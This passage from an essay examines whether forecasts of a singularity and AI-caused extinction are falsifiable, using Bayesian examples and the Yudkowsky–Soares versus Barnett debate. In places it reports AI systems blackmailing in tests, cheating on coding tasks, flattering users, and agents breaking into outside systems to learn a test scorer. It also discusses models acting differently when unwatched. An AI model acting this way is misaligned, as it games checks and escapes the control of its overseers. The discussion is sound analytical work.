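In Vienna after the First World War, Popper noticed that followers of the psychologist Alfred Adler could explain anything people did. He gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, so one had to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity was riskier because it predicted how much starlight should bend as it passes the sun, and the astronomers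 who measured this during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different amount.

Popper argued that a scientific theory has to be *falsifiable*, which means that it rules out some possible observation. He didn't say that unfalsifiable claims are false. Some ancient Greeks correctly believed that matter consists of atoms, though nobody could test the idea for about two thousand years.

In his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan imagined a man who says that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. When a visitor sees nothing there, the man says the dragon is invisible. The visitor offers to spread flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the man says the dragon floats. He adds that a heat sensor won't detect the fire because it is cold, and that paint won't stick to the dragon because it has no body. Sagan asked how this dragon differs from no dragon at all.

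The owner can't be refuted, but each excuse leaves him with a less probable claim. Suppose the visitor thinks nine dragons in ten would leave footprints. When the flour stays smooth, the odds that there is a dragon fall by a factor of ten. The owner may answer that his dragon is one of the few that float, but a floating dragon was only a tenth as probable as a dragon of any kind. After three excuses like this, his claim is a thousand times less probable than the one he started with, and he is wrong to be as confident as he was at the start.

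Popper's criterion is hard to apply to forecasts stated as probabilities. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain doesn't rule out a dry day, so strictly speaking no weather can refute it. But forecasters who give probabilities still take risks, and likelihood ratios measure the size of those risks.

Suppose an experiment has 100 possible outcomes. A vague theory assigns each a probability of 1 per cent, while a rival assigns 20 per cent to outcome 37 and splits the rest equally among the others. If outcome 37 occurs, the evidence favours the rival by 20 to 1. Someone who thought the theories equally likely should now give the vague one a probability of about 5 per cent, even though nothing has contradicted it. If any other outcome occurs, the evidence favours the vague theory, but only by about 1.2 to 1, because the rival gave that outcome 0.8 per cent. A forecaster who allows for every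 outcome can therefore never be contradicted, but he gains little credibility when a more precise rival is wrong and loses much more when the rival is right.

People who call a forecast of a technological singularity unfalsifiable may mean that nobody can check its claims about the aftermath, that the forecaster can keep moving the date, or that the forecaster can make the forecast fit anything that happens today.

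### Black holes and lost spaceships

According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing its boundary. Nobody who stays outside can ever check this, because no signal from inside can reach them. Physicists accept this prediction because the theory has passed many tests elsewhere, from the orbit of Mercury to the gravitational waves detected since 2015.

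Yudkowsky gives a similar example in his 2008 essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. A spaceship travels so far away that, because the universe is expanding, no signal from it can ever reach us again. Nobody would conclude that the crew ceases to exist at that moment. That would require adding a special rule to physics for things we can no longer observe, and there is no evidence for one. The question can also matter in practice, because the people who launch the ship want to know whether the crew will reach a new home or cease to exist.

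It can be reasonable to believe a claim that nobody can test if it follows from a theory that has passed tests. No such theory supports the dragon. To defend an aftermath this way, a forecaster has to say which tests the approach has passed and show that the aftermath follows from the part that passed them.

The second step is often harder. In an online exchange about MIRI, one participant granted that its researchers had been right to take machine intelligence seriously early on, but thought many of their more specific claims would prove wrong. He compared them to physicists who correctly expected the Higgs boson, a particle that experimenters found in 2012. Many of those physicists also expected a theory called supersymmetry to explain the particle's mass, and experiments have not supported that. Finding the boson did not test supersymmetry, because the boson could exist without it. Similarly,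 decades of better hardware support Vinge's claim that machines would become more capable, but don't test predictions about what very capable machines would do to people.

Physicists make this distinction about black holes too. General relativity gives an infinite density at the centre, which most of them take as a sign that the theory fails there. They still trust it just inside the boundary, though nobody outside can observe either place. A forecaster can likewise be confident that energy will still be conserved after Vinge's threshold without having a tested theory of what goals the machines will have.

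The comparison with black holes also makes forecasts seem less testable than they are. Nobody outside a black hole will ever see its interior, but people who live through an aftermath can compare it with the forecast. Until then, the forecast is no harder to check than a prediction of an eclipse in 2081. Astronomers can be sure of the eclipse because they have predicted so many others correctly.

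### Dates that move

A forecast without a date, such as "machines will one day surpass us", can't fail on any particular day. Vinge avoided this by giving a window of 2005 to 2030. Suppose a reader in 1993 gave even chances to two theories. The first was that the event would come in that window, with each of the 26 years equally likely, and the second was that it would not come this century. By the end of 2025, 21 of the 26 years had passed without the event. The first theory gave that a chance of 5 in 26, so the reader should have lowered the theory's probability from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent. If the theory had instead put half of its probability in the last five years, the reader should have lowered it only to 33 per cent. Either version's probability falls to zero if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030.

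Forecasters who keep moving the date can be scored in the same way if their earlier forecasts are on record. Suppose a man has said every year for sixty years that there is a 5 per cent chance of thinking machines in the next twelve months. Together, his forecasts imply a probability of about 5 per cent that all sixty years would pass without them. A rival who said 1 in 1,000 each year gave that outcome a probability of 94 per cent. The record favours the rival's forecasts by about 20 to 1, even though events never contradicted anything either forecaster said.

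In the exchange about MIRI, two people disagreed about whether a theory can be unfalsifiable when its denial isn't. One gave the example of the claim that Jesus will come again. If he comes tomorrow, the denial is refuted, but if he doesn't, neither the claim nor its denial is refuted, so only the denial is falsifiable. The other replied that believers presumably think there is some chance he will come tomorrow, so each day he doesn't is slight evidence against their claim. On his view, "falsifiable" describes a pair of theories, which are falsifiable relative to each other if people expect to see something that would make one more probable compared with the other.

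They were using the word in different senses. The first meant that an observation could logically contradict a theory, and in that sense the two claims do differ. The second meant that evidence could shift the odds. If an event would raise the odds of a claim, its absence must lower them, but the shift can be too small to matter. For example, if believers give the event a one-in-a-million chance of happening each day, about 8,200 years would have to pass without it to shift the odds against them by a factor of 20, whereas a single day could prove the people who deny it wrong.

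Forecasts about what machines *can* do are also easier to confirm than to refute. The first participant took several from a 2007 MIRI blog post, including that an AI can be charismatic and that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He thought they had held up very well, but a dull AI in 2025 would not have refuted the one about charisma, because a later AI might be more charismatic. Such a claim becomes testable when the forecaster adds a date.

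Some people in the exchange thought Barnett was asking too much when he complained that MIRI rarely predicts anything new before the end. One took the middle position that people who predict an outcome don't have to know everything that happens first, but whatever convinced them of the outcome should usually imply something about the events before it. For example, an astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit the earth may not know its colour, but she can say where in the sky it will appear next month.

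Another participant said that his own model does imply that people will probably build a fairly safe machine that can do many office jobs before they build a really dangerous one. He doubted that being right about this would persuade anybody. He was probably correct, because many people who expect no disaster also predict the safe machine. A forecaster gains credibility from a correct prediction only if he gave the outcome a higher probability than his rivals did.

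### The quarrel over *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, rather than by designing its goals. The resulting goals, they say, will differ from the intended ones in ways nobody can predict, and a system far more capable than people will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals.

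Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, so they would lose a great deal if governments followed the book's advice and stopped development of such systems.

Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand a superintelligence that kills people as proof. But millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict such plots. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, since its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly.

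According to the essay, that answer would make any behaviour suspicious. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously. This is good advice about colleagues, but it depends on the prior. A poisoner and a generous woman would both bring cookies, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and we dismiss the poisoning theory because we know from long experience that hardly any colleagues are poisoners. We have no comparable record for machines more capable than people.

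Barnett and colleagues also deny that the book's evidence supports its argument. In an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on programming tasks, praised Hitler, flattered users or encouraged their delusions. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the list fits human drives better.

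Suppose the chance of seeing the listed misbehaviour is 90 per cent if training produces alien drives, 90 per cent if it produces human ones, faults included, and 30 per cent if companies can easily make AI systems nice. The cases then count by 3 to 1 against the theory that niceness is easy, but they don't help anyone choose between alien and human drives. That would take behaviour that is common under one theory and rare under the other. S.K., who went through the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, suggests the example of some chatbots that became preoccupied with spirals and urged users to post about them. This is certainly odd, but people have founded cults around odd ideas too, so human drives might also explain it.

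If the misbehaviour counts for the book's theory, good behaviour must count against it. This follows from a rule of probability that one participant in the exchange about MIRI invoked. Anyone's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each is:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 50 per cent and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she will see misbehaviour. If seeing it would raise her probability for the theory to 55 per cent, seeing none must lower it to 30, because 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 30 = 50. If she would stay at 50 whatever she saw, misbehaviour is not evidence for the theory.

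Critics of the book can't consistently call its theory unfalsifiable and also count years of friendly chatbots as evidence against it. If the chatbots are evidence against the theory, then it made a prediction about them. The essay's stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares keep finding after the event that their theory was compatible with whatever happened. That complaint can be fair even if the theory is testable, because people can refuse to let any result count against a testable theory, as the owner of the dragon did.

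S.K. gives a reason why the theory might not predict plots yet. No existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that destroyed mankind would gain nothing, and one that knew it couldn't succeed probably wouldn't try. If that is right, the absence of plots is almost as likely under the book's theory as under its rivals, so it is hardly evidence against the book's theory. But this explanation also implies that as systems become able to get away with more, and better at telling a test from real use, they should misbehave more when they believe nobody is watching. Researchers can look for this, provided there is a period when systems are strong enough to try and still weak enough to fail.

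Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a period will help. They describe a gap between "before", when an AI can't kill everyone, and "after", when it can, and say that engineers can test their ideas only before the gap but need them to work after it. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum. They say that Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and that AI systems will pass through similar stages where people can notice and correct faults. They add that OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by fixing problems in one version after another.

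The book's forecast is untestable largely because it assumes that AI abilities will jump from harmless to unstoppable. If they do, no safe experiment can show how an unstoppable system behaves, whereas if they rise gradually, many experiments can at least show the trend. Kraus (2025), in a review of the book titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect such a sudden jump. He suggests they may have in mind how far human intelligence pulled ahead of that of chimpanzees once human brains had grown several times larger. People can observe whether machine abilities jump like this, so even the premise that prevents testing is partly testable.

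Kraus concludes that the book's thesis is unproven, which is a milder criticism than calling it unfalsifiable. He divides it into separate questions: how hard it is to give such a machine safe goals, whether a machine with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. There is already evidence on parts of each question. For example, better security at laboratories would make it harder for a machine to steal a copy of itself.

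Not everyone accepts that such evidence is necessary. When a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called it silly to answer a logical argument about the future by saying that there is no empirical evidence. He also complained that when researchers do produce the feared behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, even though it was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible. He is right that an argument can be valid without an experiment, but its conclusion is only as secure as its premises, and a premise about what training does to an AI system's goals is an empirical claim.

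A related objection is that people who fear AI describe so many routes to disaster that a new one appears whenever somebody rules out an old one. A forecast can include many routes and still be falsifiable, just as safety engineering can be tested even though an aeroplane can crash for many reasons. If a disaster could happen by five independent routes, each with a probability of 10 per cent, the total probability is 41 per cent, and ruling out two of them lowers it to 27 per cent. The objection is fair when a forecaster adds new routes just fast enough to keep the total at 41 per cent. He should have included a catch-all from the start for routes he hadn't thought of, and lowered the total as the listed ones were ruled out.

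Several commenters doubted the essay because its writers profit from AI. Others answered that MIRI's staff would lose their income if they decided the danger was small. One of the essay's writers said he had been arguing publicly against AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. A writer's motives are a reason to check which facts he leaves out, but they don't affect whether his argument is valid.

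The incidents of 2026 have not settled the matter. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents broke into the systems of outside organisations during their security tests. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the OpenAI attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scorer worked. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can say that training for success gave the agents a drive nobody intended, and that they broke into other people's computers to pursue it. Those who agree with Barnett and colleagues can say that the agents were cheating for a better score, which Barnett and colleagues had listed among the plausible risks because existing systems already did it, and that the companies found the fault and began to repair it.

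Such incidents were fairly likely under both accounts, so they don't favour either by much. They do count against the view that AI agents would stay within their instructions unless a person told them not to. What happens after the repairs will be more informative. If agents become more capable and break out less often, that supports the view that companies can make AI safe by correcting one version after another. If they break out more often or hide it better, that supports the book.

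### Signs that an approach is failing

A forecaster can answer the charge of unfalsifiability most directly by saying in advance what would count against the forecast. Vinge did this three times. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay that set out his forecast, Vinge (1993) wrote that if there was to be no singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably see this period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

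Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, suggested a law that would produce this result, in which the most that software can do grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If going from ten units of computing power to a hundred added one step of usefulness, the next step would take a thousand units and the one after that ten thousand. The signs would be that large software projects fail, demand for hardware falls behind what manufacturers can make, and software isn't good enough to help design radically new hardware.

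In his 2007 talk, Vinge put these signs in order and called the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". In this period, programming remains a job for software engineers, and projects meant to exploit better hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Buyers then stop wanting faster chips, so manufacturers slow down even though they haven't reached a physical limit. Materials research stagnates for lack of better computers. Data storage, which has a simple and regular structure, is the last thing to stop improving. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in care homes are asking what happened to the singularity.

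Most of these signs have not appeared. Individual processors did stop getting much faster in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept raising total computing power by making many processors work in parallel. Demand has not fallen either. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. And software engineers no longer do all the programming. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI system Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. This is the company's own figure, and the amount of code is a poor measure of the thinking behind it.

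Vinge's signs are therefore a test that his approach could have failed and so far hasn't. But this supports the approach only up to the present, and he also described a "hard takeoff", in which the transition might take less than 100 hours and, like an earthquake, have no obvious precursors. Anyone who predicts a hard takeoff can't treat visible progress as evidence for it or a lack of progress as evidence against it. A "soft takeoff" would take years, so there would be much more to measure.

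Not everyone has been as willing as Vinge to say what would change their minds. In another online exchange, a sceptic asked what would count as evidence against a singularity if current observations didn't. Someone offered a list that included computers no longer getting faster at doing one step after another. The sceptic pointed out that this had already happened some years before, but the list also required the halt to result from a deep physical limit, so it didn't settle anything. The sceptic objected that if people require proof that a trend can never resume, no series of observations could count against the forecast. The objection is reasonable, since a halt can make the forecast less likely without proving anything.

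Another item on the list was that the human brain might already be close to the physical limits of computation. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. By a middling estimate, the brain performs 10^18 operations a second of several bits each, so its efficiency could improve roughly a thousandfold. Even if the brain were at the limit, a more powerful machine would still be possible, because a data centre can use millions of times as much electricity.

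For the mechanism that Good described, the important question is whether AI speeds up AI research. These observations would help to answer it:

| What to watch | Counts for the mechanism | Counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall rate of AI progress | It rises as machines do more of the research | It stays the same although machines do most of the research |
| Human help on research tasks | Machines need less of it, and outside experts accept the results | Machines need as much as before on longer tasks |
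| Effort needed for each advance | It grows more slowly than the machines improve | It grows faster than the machines improve |

METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the doubling time for recent models nearer to four months. In the spring, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's present tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons, so the measure became unreliable just as the systems reached the tasks that matter most for research.

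Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index. After April 2024 the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch page, with data up to September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress thus sped up once and has been steady since. AI research by AI systems can't explain much of that acceleration, because the acceleration came before they did a significant share of the research. If their growing share is now speeding up progress, the index doesn't show it yet.

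Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company's own models made these ratings, and people still supervise the work. The figure measures who does the work, not how fast research moves. If 26 per cent of the working time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. In an independent test that Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

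Both sides could now commit to numbers. For example, they might estimate how likely Epoch's index is to be still rising by less than 20 points a year at the end of 2028 if machines lead most AI research by then. An enthusiast might say 10 per cent and a sceptic 80 per cent. If machines do lead most of the research, a rise that slow would favour the sceptic's view by 8 to 1, and a faster one would favour the enthusiast's by 4.5 to 1. Either result would be evidence about whether the approach is continuing, though it would not show what the aftermath is like.

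### Forecasts that nobody may be left to score

A further problem with forecasts of human extinction is that a track record can never favour the more pessimistic forecaster, because nobody would survive extinction to compare the scores. If one forecaster gives extinction a 30 per cent chance and another gives it none, the second will have the better score as long as anyone is alive to check, even if the true risk was 90 per cent.

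We can instead score what forecasters say about the years before. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in their book about an AI called Sable, and Kraus identifies several of its assumptions about society. The company that builds Sable does no real safety testing, no government has meaningful rules for AI, and intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. He finds these unrealistic even for the present. The story is an illustration, not a forecast, but if someone predicts that events will go roughly this way, we can check the prediction long before the end. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI found within about a week that its own agents were probably responsible. That counts slightly against the assumption that humans would be blamed, although those agents were far less capable than Sable.

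Some people have tried to bet on whether the world will end or be transformed. Under the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter who takes the danger seriously said an ordinary bet is useless to him, because money will be worth nothing to him once everyone is dead or unimaginably rich. He would have to receive the money now and pay it back with a premium if the world was still normal in 2035. A sceptic was interested, but thought there was a 25 per cent chance that he would not be repaid for ordinary reasons, such as the other man defaulting.

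That risk limits which disagreements a bet can settle. Suppose the sceptic, who thinks disaster almost impossible, could instead earn the return on world stocks. To make up for a 25 per cent chance of losing his money, he has to ask for at least 1.33 times that return. A borrower who means to repay will accept those terms only if he sees more than a 25 per cent chance that he won't have to. The two men discussed a repayment of twice the stock return, which makes sense for the borrower only if he puts that chance above 50 per cent. Someone who thinks the danger is 20 per cent strongly disagrees with the sceptic, but no terms would be acceptable to both of them.

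## Whether deep uncertainty is a reason for calm or for concern

The two men who discussed a bet on disaster could say roughly how likely they thought it was. Other people refuse to give odds because they think nobody knows enough about such futures for a number to be meaningful. Some of them conclude that worrying is pointless, and others that there is strong reason to worry. The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known case for calm.

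### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, says that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". Their country's power kept them fairly safe, and no new technology radically changed their world. He expects AI to end this, and compares it to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea that printing would help to bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, or that it would spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. The first people to burn fossil fuels on a large scale also had no real idea what would follow. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but not the medium-term ones.

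He therefore declines to argue on their own terms with people who predict human extinction. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is rather unlikely.

Cowen also distrusts the way people come to hold such views. Because destroying things is easier than creating them, a story in which everything ends is shorter and easier to tell than one in which many things keep working together. The more someone thinks about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become, and they mistake this for knowledge, which Cowen calls "an illusion of predictability". The psychological experiments on imagining events give him some support, since people who repeatedly pictured an event they were unsure about came to believe in it more.

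Cowen doesn't claim that AI poses no danger. He supports research on making it safe and has funded some of it. But he thinks no one can choose to keep things as they are, because the calm period is ending anyway, so he would rather have the benefits of AI, which he expects to considerably outweigh the harm.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The safe uncertainty fallacy is his name for inferring that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth, people would have no idea what was going to happen, but they wouldn't take that as a reason to relax.

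Alexander couldn't find a version of Cowen's argument that avoided the fallacy. One version appealed to base rates, and he countered it with a competing base rate. Another held that extinction is only one of many possible futures. If someone lists 100 things the aliens might do, and one is killing everybody, that outcome may seem to have a 1 per cent chance. Making the list longer could bring the figure below half a per cent.

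But the items on such a list need not be equally likely, and they aren't equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers a great many possibilities, while another of Alexander's examples has the aliens handing out gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years for religious reasons. A pessimist could use the same method to get a 99 per cent chance that the aliens kill everybody, by listing 99 ways for them to do it and a single item for all the ways people might survive.

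Cowen is right that every specific future is unlikely. A bridge player has about 1 chance in 635 billion of being dealt any particular hand of thirteen cards. Yet she has a 70 per cent chance of holding at least one ace, because so many of those hands contain one. The likelihood of extinction depends on whether it is like being dealt one particular hand or like holding an ace, and we can't find that out by counting scenarios.

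The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, argues that broad predictions can hold even when the details are unknowable. After humans mastered fire, someone could have predicted that they would multiply and dominate the other animals. Similarly, he expects that machines more intelligent and much faster than people would take control of the future, and that most of the ways this could happen would be very bad for us.

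It is easy to think of the right broad prediction once everybody knows what happened. A well-informed person in 1450 might have predicted just as confidently that printing would strengthen the Catholic Church by giving every priest the same prayer book. Still, Mowshowitz has shown that Cowen's examples don't rule out all long-range prediction. He goes too far when he adds that a true agnostic should consider all possible arrangements of matter, most of which contain nothing of value. No process picks the future at random from arrangements of matter, so counting them has the same flaw as the list of 100 scenarios, this time in support of pessimism.

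Alexander also considered a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, he says, doctors told people there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans, before anyone had studied it. He gives AI a 33 per cent chance of causing extinction, and complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 per cent, 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

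Cowen called this reply "a gross misrepresentation". In his answer, quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #6: Agents of Change*, he said Alexander had ignored his main point, that all this is happening anyway. He said Alexander had also left out China, the way historians reason, and the possibility that people can't make AI much safer until they see more of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270* mentions that part of the quarrel was over whether Alexander had misread the essay.

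Alexander had been somewhat unfair to Cowen, because much of Cowen's essay is about what to do, not how likely extinction is. Alexander answered that these are separate questions. If China won't stop burning coal, that is a serious obstacle to limiting climate change, but it doesn't make a warmer planet safer.

Cowen's argument about China also depends on the kind of forecast he says nobody can make. Mowshowitz gives a hypothetical example in which the probability that everyone dies is 50 per cent if America builds very powerful AI quickly and 75 per cent if China does. On those figures, perhaps America should go first. But nobody can tell which probability is higher if nothing can be said about either.

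In April 2023, Cowen asked on his blog Marginal Revolution for a refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high, and found none. Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, agreed that worried researchers had not tried hard enough to write formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case, and had another under review, but he doubted that a formal model would add much. Cowen said that the lack of a paper didn't make the claims wrong. It is weak evidence against them, because in 2023 the field was small and mostly published on internet forums.

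The following month, Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, shared a summary of his position that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. This is a better argument than agnosticism because it weighs the loss of freedom against the reduction in risk. By 2025 he was making broad forecasts himself. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) expected both an age of flourishing and a crisis over what it means to be a person. They may be right, but a consistent agnostic would have to call flourishing a distant possibility too.

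### Are bloxors greeblic?

Alexander's rule for complete ignorance is to answer 50 per cent, as when someone asks whether bloxors are greeblic and you have no idea what either word means. Anyone who gives a different figure must know something, and should say what it is.

The rule is an instance of the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the answer depends on how you divide the possibilities. Suppose you learn that greeblic things are either smooth or rough. Bloxors could then be smooth and greeblic, rough and greeblic, or not greeblic. If each possibility gets a third, the probability that bloxors are greeblic rises to 67 per cent, although you have learned nothing about bloxors. If you instead divide only non-greeblic things, into nine kinds, it falls to 10 per cent.

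The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a version with numbers. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and nobody knows anything else about them. The chance that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less seems to be one half. But such a cube has faces of 1 square centimetre or less, and because faces can be as large as 4 square centimetres, the chance also seems to be one quarter. The same reasoning applied to volume gives one eighth.

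Fifty per cent is still a reasonable answer to whether bloxors are greeblic, because whoever made up the question could as easily have asked whether they are ungreeblic. But hardly any real question is that obscure. Everyone knows what "everybody will be dead by 2100" means, and knows a good deal about people, machines and the past, so ignorance about AI is no reason to start from 50 per cent. Alexander doesn't start there either, since he says he reached his 33 per cent after a lot of thought.

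Cowen's complaint that Alexander had ignored "Knightian uncertainty" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't, as with an airline's business thirty years from now. On one view, nobody should put a number on this kind of uncertainty. But a reader of Ngo's post on the subject pointed out that Knight himself allowed for "estimates" in such cases, and long-range forecasts are estimates.

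Someone who dislikes single numbers can give a range, such as 1 to 60 per cent, but that doesn't lead to calm either. When people can bet on a barrel with known proportions of black and yellow balls or one with unknown proportions, many prefer the known barrel. If they treated AI the same way, the uncertainty would make them more cautious.

Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, suggests leaving probabilities aside at first. A worried person could say that she has thought about AI a lot and sees hardly any paths to survival. Her listener might translate that into 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on how far he trusts anyone's reasoning about the future, but the two could still discuss the paths. This is sensible advice for a conversation, but as Ngo recognises, it only postpones the disagreement, because someone eventually has to decide how much to prepare for the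 unexpected.

### A probability for what nobody has listed

One of Ngo's readers noted that people can set aside some probability for things they haven't thought of. This is the catch-all, and people made it far too small in the experiment with the car that wouldn't start. Sometimes people can estimate how large it should be.

Suppose a town has a record of its last 200 emergencies. Most are fires, floods and burst pipes, but 30 are the only one of their kind, such as the escape of a circus elephant. The chance that the next emergency will be of a kind not on the record is then about

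30/200 = 15 per cent.

The reason is that 30 of the 200 emergencies had no other of the same kind on the list, so each would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 199. These make up 15 per cent of the emergencies, and the next emergency is in nearly the same position with respect to all 200.

This is the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, published it in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken German codes during the war. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied this line of work to Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words, and 14,376 different words appear in them only once, so the next word of a newly discovered work would have a 1.6 per cent chance of being new. In 1985, a scholar attributed a 429-word poem to Shakespeare. By the estimate it should contain about seven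 words that he hadn't used elsewhere, and it contains nine. (Other scholars doubt that he wrote it.)

We can make this prediction without imagining any of the new words. But the estimate assumes that the next item comes from the same process as the earlier ones. If Shakespeare had started writing in Italian, nearly every word would have been new. If the town builds a chemical works, its old record is no longer a good guide to how often surprises will happen there.

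Vinge's threshold is a change of this kind. A historian could list 200 consequences of past inventions, find that 30 were unique, and put the chance of a new kind of consequence at 15 per cent. That estimate might be reasonable for the next human invention. If the inventors were machines far more intelligent than people, it would probably be much too low, and the historian couldn't tell from the record by how much.

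The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the town clerk treats every emergency as its own kind, for instance because no two fires burned the same building, all 200 are unique and the estimate makes the next one certain to be new. The clerk needs a reason to group emergencies, such as that they require the same equipment.

Even with a well-chosen catch-all, we don't know whether the surprises will be good or bad. Another reader of Ngo's post argued that doubting one's own model of AI is reassuring only if there is some reason to expect a good outcome when the model is wrong. Suppose two people each give their own model a 50% chance of being right. The table shows their overall probability of disaster under two views of what happens if the model is wrong.

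| Probability of disaster from the person's own model | Overall, if disaster is 2% likely when the model is wrong | Overall, if disaster is 50% likely when the model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 46% | 70% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 25.5% |

Doubt pulls both people towards whatever they expect when their models fail.

### When a new possibility comes to mind

People also have to change their probabilities when somebody mentions a possibility they had never considered. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it works only with possibilities that already have a prior.

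In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule for revising probabilities when someone becomes aware of a new possibility. The old possibilities become less likely, but the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. Suppose a detective gives the butler a 60 per cent chance of being the murderer, the cook 30 and the gardener 10. She then realises that a neighbour had a key, and gives the neighbour 20 per cent. The others fall to 48, 24 and 8, so the butler is still twice as likely as the cook.

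One of Ngo's readers similarly assumed that unknown possibilities apply equally to everything, so they can't change how anyone ranks their hypotheses. This assumption often holds, but the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson showed that it can fail. In one of their examples, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He decides that they are probably lovers rather than just friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for him. An affair should now seem less likely *compared with* friendship, because the visit counted as evidence for an affair only while he could think of no innocent explanation.

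Forecasters can be in the same position. A slowdown in productivity looks like strong evidence against an economic explosion until somebody points out that firms may take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electric motors. Because this possibility weakens evidence that had favoured one side, it doesn't lower the probability of every forecast equally.

If the detective had kept a 20 per cent catch-all from the start, she could have taken the neighbour's share from that and left the other suspects alone. By Good and Turing's reasoning, though, finding something new may mean there is more left to discover, not less. If the town's next emergency is of a new kind, 31 of the 201 emergencies on record will be the only ones of their kind, and the chance of another surprise will rise slightly, to 15.4 per cent.

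### Choosing what one cannot imagine

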